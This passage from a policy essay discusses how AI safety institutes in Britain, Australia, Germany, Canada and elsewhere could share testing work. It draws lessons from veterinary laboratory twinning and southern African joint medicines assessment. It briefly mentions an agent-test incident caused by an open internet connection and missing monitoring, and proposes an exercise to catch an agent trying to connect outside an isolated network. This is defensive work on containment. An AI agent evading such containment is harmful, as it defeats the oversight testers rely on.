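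AISI could often share part of a finding. For example, it could tell Australia that an agent completed 25 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, and at which step it usually stopped, without sharing the agent's commands. An Australian engineer on secondment in London could also learn sensitive methods without any files leaving the building. But a developer might object to a foreign secondee, and a ban like the one that kept Anthropic's models from foreign nationals could exclude both British and Australian staff.

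Close sharing can also spread mistakes, and Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture". For example, a partner that had copied AISI's set-up in June would also have copied the open internet connection and missing monitoring involved in the July incident. Partners should therefore repeat some of AISI's tests with their own prompts and settings, even though this looks wasteful.

Thurnherr wrote from the point of view of the two leading institutes and treated them as similarly well placed, though she warned that they might lose their information advantage. In September 2026 Britain lost part of that advantage to the United States, and for Mythos 5.1 AISI was in the position her framework assigns to the smaller members.

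### Ways to depend less on others

Australia could try to deal with developers directly. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* includes "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, along with joint safety research. With a similar agreement, Australia would not depend on AISI for access, but it would still depend on the developer and the US government. According to Reuters, AISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in April, but these did not get it access to Mythos 5.1. A smaller country also has less to bargain with, though it could offer tests that the developer can't easily do itself, such as fraud tests in local languages.

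An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill also has a reason to be lenient. Wählisch points out that the developer can mention government testing in its publications without revealing what the testers found. A good agreement would at least let the institute publish a short summary of its findings whenever the developer cites the testing.

Legal powers would deal with this problem better. In August Narayan defended Britain's voluntary system but did not rule out a law on testing before release. Such a law could ban companies from selling a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it. AISI could then criticise freely, and a developer that withheld a model would lose British customers.

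But a condition on sales works only if the company wants to sell. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a law of this kind would not have secured access to it. If the US government told a company not to share a model and Britain insisted on a test, the company could obey both by staying out of the British market. It would lose a lot of revenue by staying out of a market as large as the EU's, less by staying out of Britain's and quite little by staying out of New Zealand's. Small countries that passed such laws on their own might get new models later.

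Testing after release needs far less cooperation. Anyone with a customer account can start on the first day, and the results carry less risk, so AISI could discuss its findings more freely with partners. This suits most regulators, because the products they supervise are already on sale. It doesn't help with models that never go on general sale, such as Mythos Preview. It also comes too late to prevent the first misuse, and a customer account doesn't give access to the version without safeguards, which a serious test of dangerous abilities may need.

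For a small partner, testing models after release is still the best place to begin. Its staff get regular practice and can publish what they find, without needing a foreign government's agreement. They would also be more useful to AISI and to developers when they later asked for early access. Legal powers are worth pursuing if a country has a large market or can act together with its neighbours. A direct agreement is a useful addition if a country can get one, but it shouldn't build its institute around it.

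Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar shift for AISI itself. They think it can offer much beyond pre-release testing, such as making Inspect a common standard and researching how to verify developers' claims. They also warn it not to overstretch its technical staff. Burnham's offer to other countries makes that warning more pressing, because an engineer sent to Ottawa or Canberra for six months would be unavailable to test models in London. Without extra funding for this work, AISI will probably provide training to very few of the many countries it advises, and its advice to them will be limited.

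### Germany's choices

Germany will soon have to make these choices. In June 2026 its National Security Council decided to create an AI Security Institute, known as DE-AISI, to analyse advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. The idea had gained attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against German banks. On 30 June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI, which AISI lists among its publications. In early September four cities were still competing to host the German institute, according to Wählisch.

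Its purpose was also unsettled. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants it to study threats from frontier models and stay out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want a wider remit that includes privacy, ethics, and the use of AI in jobs, health care and policing. The choice affects how much access the institute needs to unreleased models. It would need them for most of its most important work on frontier threats, but it could do most of its work on recruitment software with products already in use.

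Unlike Australia and Canada, Germany could lend staff from DE-AISI to the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models. The staff would gain experience of testing that is backed by law as well as companies' goodwill. However, the AI Office would be in charge, and its powers may not cover a model that a company keeps off the European market. It therefore makes sense for Germany to work with both the AI Office and the UK institute.

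Wählisch wants the government to decide in advance what happens when the institute finds a serious problem. Germany's cybersecurity agency, its network regulator and the AI Office might each have a role, and it must be clear which of them can demand a correction. He also recommends stable funding and freedom to publish inconvenient findings, citing the example of the American institute, which the Trump administration renamed in 2025 and refocused on national security and competitiveness.

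Secure testing would be a good first subject for real twinning between Britain and Germany. Developers are unlikely to trust a new institute with an unreleased model until the institute can contain it, and AISI has recent, painful experience of what can go wrong. The two governments could agree that within 18 months German staff will run an agent test on an isolated network with live monitoring, at a cost fixed in advance. AISI's engineers would then spend a week trying to make the agent connect to something outside the network. If the German team caught every attempt, it would have a skill it could use on any model and a strong case for asking developers for access to unreleased ones.

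## Twinned veterinary laboratories and medicines regulators that assess jointly

No two AI institutes are known to have completed a twinning project like the one suggested for Britain and Germany, so nobody can say how often such projects work. Veterinary laboratories have been twinning since 2008 and had completed 100 projects by the end of 2025. Medicines regulators in southern Africa have shared the work of assessing applications since 2013. Both groups started with a problem familiar to small AI institutes: a few well-equipped bodies had most of the expertise, but the rest still had to make decisions.

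### How two laboratories become partners

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body in Paris, founded its Laboratory Twinning Programme in 2006. The programme relies on WOAH's Reference Centres, which are laboratories and other institutes that WOAH recognises as authorities on a disease or subject. These centres test samples for other countries, train people and give advice. *Reporting on 16 years of laboratory capacity building while exploring the future* (Marrana, Appiah and colleagues, 2022), a peer-reviewed account by the programme's manager and others, reports that there were 266 centres in May 2022, nearly half of them in rich countries in WOAH's European region. WOAH wanted twinning to spread the expertise more evenly.

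In each project a Reference Centre, the "parent", works with a laboratory that wants to improve, the "candidate". Under WOAH's *Laboratory Twinning Guide* (2025), the lead scientists should ideally know each other already. If they don't, WOAH strongly recommends a visit to the candidate first, with no commitment to go ahead. It looks for partners who speak the same language and can reach each other without long journeys. If either side is slow to answer emails at this stage, WOAH suggests postponing the project, because people too busy to reply may also be too busy for the training.

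WOAH also sets entry conditions, based on a 2025 evaluation of the programme. The candidate needs safe buildings, running water, power with a backup generator, an internet connection and enough staff to train. Its national veterinary authority must commit the funding needed to maintain the project's results. The parent's managers must agree to the time their staff will spend, and WOAH discourages any team from leading more than two projects at once. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) may need a similar limit.

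The partners then write a plan with objectives, activities, a budget, reporting dates and a list of risks. The directors of both laboratories and both countries' delegates to WOAH must support it in writing. A commission of specialists considers whether the topic matters to the region, whether the plan is feasible and whether its diagnostic methods match WOAH's standards. The commission meets only in February and September, so partners who just miss the February meeting wait about seven months.

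### Money, training and proficiency tests

Projects usually last one to three years, a range WOAH prefers because changes of staff and management tend to disrupt longer ones. The median project takes three years and has a budget of €90,000 (Marrana, 2025). Most of the money comes from donors through WOAH, which generally pays the parent no more than half at the start and the rest as reports come in.

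The budget can cover travel, shipping, some courses, and reagents (the chemicals used in laboratory tests), but not salaries, equipment or construction. Spending on reagents and other consumables may not exceed 30% of the rest of the budget. This limit is 23% of the total, or about €21,000 for a median project. WOAH therefore pays mainly for people to learn from one another, and the candidate's own government or another donor has to pay for the laboratory.

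Training includes short secondments, visits in both directions, workshops and everyday questions by email or video call. WOAH wants trainees who communicate well and are in a position to teach their colleagues. It also says training should make the candidate self-reliant.

Partners can check the candidate's progress with a proficiency test, in which an organiser sends several laboratories identical samples and only the organiser knows what they contain. Suppose it posts ten vials of blood serum to each of five laboratories, and six of the ten contain antibodies to *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects cattle and people. A laboratory that reports antibodies in seven vials may have contaminated a sample, used a bad reagent or misread a result, and has to find out which. If all five laboratories get the same vial wrong, the organiser should suspect the vial. The test covers every step from unpacking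 the box to writing the report, so it can expose mistakes that a trainer at the bench would miss.

### A hundred completed projects

WOAH (2026) reports that laboratories had completed 100 projects by 31 December 2025, while 17 were under way and three were awaiting administrative clearance. The programme had led directly to 24 new Reference Centres. WOAH's list by country totals only 22, but Marrana and colleagues had earlier listed one each in Botswana and South Korea, which would account for the difference.

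So there is roughly one new centre for every four completed projects. The true success rate is probably higher, because not every project aims for Reference Centre status and a project can be useful without it. Namibia's Central Veterinary Laboratory worked with Germany's Friedrich Loeffler Institute on diagnosing rabies. *From Field Tests to Molecular Tools* reports that the partners improved existing methods and quickly introduced new ones, which made diagnosis much more reliable. Namibia also gained a Reference Centre through twinning, but better diagnosis would have helped its campaign against dog rabies even without one.

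The new centres are unevenly spread. By May 2022, Africa had received 48 of the 114 projects started but gained two of the 15 new centres. Asia and the Pacific had 29 projects and eight new centres, four of them in China. Marrana's July 2025 slides, published by WOAH's African office, include a second set of figures that appears to cover Africa alone, with 43 completed projects and four new centres. If so, about 9% of completed African projects produced a new centre, compared with 35% elsewhere.

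Marrana and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. African candidates may have started too far behind, they may have lacked the money to build on what they learned, or they may not have wanted a status that brings expenses and duties. China, Brazil, India and Russia all gained centres, and Marrana and colleagues note that wealthier countries seem better able to keep investing after a project ends. On this evidence, twinning works best for laboratories that are already fairly capable, although the programme is meant to help the weakest.

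Donors also influence what laboratories learn. Nearly all the early projects dealt with avian influenza. More money became available for haemorrhagic fevers after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and for African swine fever once it began spreading in Asia. A country with a different main problem had to wait for a donor to take an interest. AI institutes could easily face the same difficulty if their funders paid only for training on the latest cause of alarm.

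### After the parent leaves

WOAH's 2025 evaluation found that twinning had helped in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and South America, though to varying degrees. Projects did better if the topic was a national priority and the laboratory already had some capacity. But staff turnover and political instability proved "unsurmountable barriers". WOAH's summary does not give the number of laboratories that lost their new skills, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is.

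Turnover does so much damage because a laboratory can easily lose its only trained specialist. If, hypothetically, a specialist has a 25% chance of leaving each year, the chance that she is still there after three years is 42%. With three specialists who decide independently, the chance that at least one remains is 81%. The real figure would be lower, because a pay freeze or a change of government may lead all three to leave. Training several people and having them teach others is still the cheapest protection a laboratory has against turnover.

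Money is a separate problem. *From Laboratory Missions to Twinning Projects* (Lasley, Caraccio and colleagues, 2023) covers veterinary laboratories that WOAH's experts had assessed, whether or not they had been twinned. These laboratories used only 30% to 51% of the testing capacity that their staff and equipment allowed, and only 13% could spend their own revenue directly. Testing at home cost on average 59% more than sending samples to an international reference laboratory. A government that tests at home will have to pay the extra every year, though it may have good reasons to, since a disease can spread while a sample is in the post.

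Abu Dhabi's agriculture and food safety authority had government backing. It worked with an Italian partner on camel diseases from 2015 to 2020 and became a WOAH Collaborating Centre, one of the two kinds of Reference Centre. WOAH (2023) lists strong government support for maintaining new skills among the successes of twinning in the Middle East.

These figures don't show how much the laboratories would have improved without twinning. *Using standard and institutional mentorship models to implement SLMTA in Kenya*, a small study in human medicine, does include a comparison. It followed eight regional laboratories through a quality programme, some of them twinned with research institutions. Halfway through, the twinned laboratories had improved nearly twice as much as the others. By the end of the year, they had gained 44 percentage points and the others 38. With so few laboratories, the six-point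 gap could be due to chance, and twinning may have done little more than speed up the early gains.

Gains can also disappear. *Quality and resilience of clinical laboratories in Rwanda* found that quality fell at most clinical laboratories after similar support ended. Five laboratories that kept their mentors and annual assessments had more encouraging results. The Rwandan programme used mentoring rather than twinning, but a twinned laboratory faces the same risk when its partner leaves.

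The European Union has used twinning on a larger scale since 1998 to help ministries and agencies in countries that hope to join it. An official from a member state works inside the partner institution as a resident adviser, and both sides commit to specific results. According to the European Commission's *Review of Twinning in Turkey* (2019), the country receiving the help is the sole owner of the project. *Second Generation Twinning* (2004), an outside evaluation for the Commission, found that about 40% of the effectiveness and efficiency ratings for 86 projects were negative. The evaluators still considered twinning essential because private consultants lacked the necessary knowledge of EU law, but they doubted that the results would last without wider civil service reform. The OMAS Consortium's *Ad Hoc Report on Twinning* (2001) had already blamed weak administration and funding. The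 British agreements lack a named capability and date. Adding them would make failure easier to see, but these findings, though old, are a reason not to expect too much, because a target can't keep trained officials in their jobs.

### One medicine, several regulators

Southern Africa's medicines regulators began sharing their routine work in 2013. They had all faced large backlogs, struggled to keep staff, and lacked the skill to assess certain kinds of product. Their governments had agreed in 1999 to cooperate on registering medicines, as *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* recounts, but this produced no joint assessments for more than a decade.

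The heads of the medicines agencies of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia decided to try joint assessment, in a scheme named ZaZiBoNa after the first two letters of each country. According to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*, they first met in Windhoek in October 2013, with support from the World Health Organization. The region's health ministers endorsed the scheme in 2014, after it had started. All 16 members of the Southern African Development Community later joined, nine of them as active participants. Southeast Asia's AI safety network, by contrast, began with a declaration by heads of government and has not yet done any joint work.

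Suppose a company wants to sell a generic blood-pressure tablet in Namibia, Zambia, Zimbabwe and Mozambique. It submits a file, called a dossier, to each country's regulator and agrees to a joint assessment. The dossier describes how the company makes the tablet, how long it keeps, and whether it delivers the drug into the blood as the original medicine does.

The participating countries' regulators take turns as lead assessor. When Zimbabwe leads, for example, its staff study the dossier and write the first report, and assessors from another country, such as Zambia, check the report against the dossier. The participating countries then discuss the findings, send their questions to the company, and agree on a joint recommendation once they have the answers. By leading, each country's staff learn to write reports that colleagues abroad will examine closely.

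ZaZiBoNa is not a legal authority, so after the recommendation, Namibia, Zambia, Zimbabwe and Mozambique each decide under their own law whether the tablet can be sold. Any of them can disagree with the others.

By December 2021 the regulators had assessed 333 dossiers together, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*. If nine regulators had each assessed all of them alone, they would have written 2,997 reports. One lead report and one peer review per dossier comes to 666 pieces of work, less than a quarter as many. The actual saving was smaller, since few companies apply in all nine countries and the joint meetings take time. Even so, joint assessment probably freed a lot of time for agencies with long backlogs.

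### Where the months go

The median time from application to joint recommendation was 12 months, much shorter than some members reported for their own procedures but longer than ZaZiBoNa's 330-day target for the whole approval. Unless the target excludes the time companies spend answering questions, at least half of the applications had missed it before any country began its national decision.

*Evaluation of the Performance of the South Africa Regulatory Agency* compares ZaZiBoNa's target with South Africa's median approval time for medicines with new active ingredients, which was more than four years, almost five times as long. The comparison overstates ZaZiBoNa's advantage because it sets a target against an actual result, and because ZaZiBoNa deals mainly with generics, which are easier to assess than new drugs.

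Some of the delay comes from paperwork the countries never merged. *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices of Countries* found that regulators sent companies their questions about the same product at different times because each had its own procedure. In the tablet example, Zambia might write to the company in March and Mozambique in May, so the company would have to answer two sets of letters about one assessment.

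The last step varies even more. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines of Countries* compares how long six regulators allow for the authorisation itself:

| Country | Time for national authorisation |
|---|---|
| South Africa | Target of 14 days |
| Namibia, Tanzania, Zambia | Target of under 30 days |
| Zimbabwe | Target of 60 days, including time for the company to respond |
| Mozambique | More than 180 days in practice |

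If all four countries in the example received the recommendation on the same day, Zambians could get the tablet five months before Mozambicans. Joint assessment has spared the regulators a lot of repeated scientific work, but patients in each country still have to wait for their own national regulator's decision.

### Why a frontier model is harder to share

AI evaluators cannot simply copy either arrangement, because they work with a very different object:

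| | Veterinary laboratories | Medicines regulators | Evaluators of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they examine | A sample from an animal | A company's dossier | A running model |
| How they get it | From animals in their own country, or by post | The company must submit it to sell the medicine | The developer agrees, or they wait for release |
| What they compare it with | Samples with known contents | For a generic, the original medicine | Scores of other models, if they have them |
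| Methods | WOAH's manuals | Established requirements for dossiers | Partly agreed for simple tests, unsettled for agents |
| How soon the object changes | Slowly for most diseases | Rarely, once a medicine is approved | Within weeks or months |

Access to the evidence matters most in joint assessment. Even a small medicines regulator gets to see a company's dossier, because the company cannot legally sell its product if it withholds it. An AI developer, by contrast, loses nothing by withholding an unreleased model from Kenya or Canada. Taking turns as lead assessor would not help ten institutes that all lacked access to Anthropic's next model. Joint assessment therefore suits products already on sale, especially in the EU, where national authorities can demand documents from the companies they supervise.

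ZaZiBoNa's experience with generics also offers little guidance on assessing frontier models. Assessors can check whether a generic behaves like the original medicine. A frontier model is more like a medicine with a new active ingredient, and some of the region's regulators had gone two years without receiving an application for such a medicine. The closest AI equivalent to a generic is a familiar kind of product, such as a customer-service chatbot built on a well-known model.

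AI develops too quickly for the timetables that veterinary laboratories and medicines regulators use. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the cyber capabilities of AI models would grow about sixfold in the 12 months that ZaZiBoNa needs for a recommendation. A twinning plan that named a specific cyber test might be out of date by the time a commission like WOAH's approved it. Partners in AI evaluation should instead agree on a skill, such as building and running a test of agents, and choose the models and tasks a few weeks before each exercise.

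The entry conditions are worth keeping, with a requirement for computing power replacing the one for running water. A candidate institute needs at least two or three permanent staff, secure storage and a computing budget that will continue after the project. WOAH's refusal to pay for equipment would be a poor rule to copy. Kenya's institute has no publicly documented computing power of its own, so training alone could leave its staff with skills they could not use. A donated machine would help for a while, but a yearly budget would be better because the team will also have to pay to query closed models and replace ageing hardware.

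### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

The proficiency test carries over best, because it needs no developer's permission. An organiser can choose a model with public weights, so that every institute can run the same version. The three teams in the network's 2025 hacking strand did something similar when they ran one standard test to check that their setups agreed. But teams can agree and all be wrong, so in a proficiency test the organiser compares their results with a reference answer they haven't seen.

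Nobody knows a language model's full ability as surely as a laboratory knows what it put in a vial, but the organiser can set a workable reference score. It spends two months on one model, trying prompts, tools and repeated attempts until the score stops rising. It then gives the other institutes a week to see how high they can score with the same model on the same kind of tasks.

Laboratories often express such results as a *z*-score:

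*z* = (participant's result − reference result) / standard deviation

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and one beyond −3 or 3 calls for an investigation. Suppose the organiser got the model to solve 60% of 200 tasks. If each participant reports one attempt per task, chance alone gives a standard deviation of at most √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.46 percentage points. An institute that reports 55% has a *z*-score of −1.4, which is acceptable. One that reports 48% has a *z*-score of −3.5, which is very unlikely to be bad luck. Its staff probably stopped trying too early or set the model up badly.

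This would fill a gap in the written guidance, because a team with a low *z*-score would know that the weakness was in its own work, not in the model. If a participant scores above the organiser's 60%, the organiser should raise the reference score.

The organiser could test scoring in the same way, by sending every team 100 recorded answers that a panel of experienced reviewers had already judged. The Kenyan and Japanese reviewers' verdicts on the fraud tasks differed widely in July 2025. If both scored the same English records, they would find out whether they were applying different rules. The organiser could also hide a fault in one task, such as a wrong file name, and see who noticed.

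Passing would show only that an institute could handle that kind of test on that kind of model. A team that drew out the full capabilities of a modest open-weight model might still fail to do so with a successor to Mythos Preview, and an institute would need to renew its pass at least once a year. The exercise would be cheap, though, and an institute outside the network, such as one in Gabon, could take part if someone lent it a suitable machine.

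### Taking turns as lead assessor

Rotating the lead role would change who learns most from a joint test. So far the British and Singaporean institutes have had the most practice making the difficult choices. Under ZaZiBoNa's system, Kenya would eventually have to decide what counted as fraud, set the scoring rules and defend them to the other members.

The EU's national authorities could start with a product on sale in several countries. If Latvia, Portugal and Greece all received complaints about the same image editor, Latvia could lead, design the prompts and write the first report. Portugal would review it, and all three would agree on the findings before each authority made its own decision. Unlike the EU panel's rapporteurs, who are independent experts, the lead assessors would be the authorities' own staff and would still be there for the next case.

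The reviewer would need to do more than a ZaZiBoNa peer reviewer. A second assessor of a medicine works from the same dossier as the first, but a report on an AI product may look sound even if the testers stopped too soon. As the reviewer, Portugal should therefore rerun perhaps a tenth of the prompts and try some of its own. If the lead is inexperienced, the group should pick an experienced reviewer.

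ZaZiBoNa's delays suggest two further rules. The authorities should send the company all their questions in a single list, with one deadline for the answers. They should also agree beforehand how long each country may take to make its own decision. For an AI product, the whole assessment should take weeks, and the report should name the version tested and the changes that would require a new test. Otherwise Greece might rule on an editor that the company had already replaced.

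Members could rotate the lead much less freely when evaluating an unreleased frontier model, because the developer would have to trust the lead institute with the model. Other members could still review the plan and the analysis, and perhaps records with the dangerous details removed, if the developer allowed it.

### A handover that tests the smaller body alone

WOAH counts a twinning as successful if it meets its objectives in a reasonable time and the candidate then has the resources and capacity to serve its country and region while staying in touch with the parent. It sends both partners questionnaires two and five years after the project ends. They cover whether the candidate still works on the topic, helps its neighbours and gets enough support from its national authority.

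These are good questions, and AI institutes should likewise ask them years later. But the answers come from the people who ran the project, who have an interest in calling it a success. Two years is also too long to wait in AI, because a team might miss several generations of models in that time.

A better handover would end with a test that the smaller institute carries out alone. A British project with Canada, for example, could use a newly released model that neither side has examined. The Canadians would choose the question, write or select the tasks, run the model, check the scoring and write the report. AISI would test the same model separately, and the two teams would compare results only after both had finished. If the Canadians found the model much weaker than AISI did, the project would continue until they had found out why.

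The Canadians should do it again six months later with a different model and at least one team member who was not part of the original training. If that person can do the job, the skill no longer depends on the few people AISI taught, and Canada has some protection against staff turnover, which WOAH's evaluation named as a barrier twinning could not overcome.
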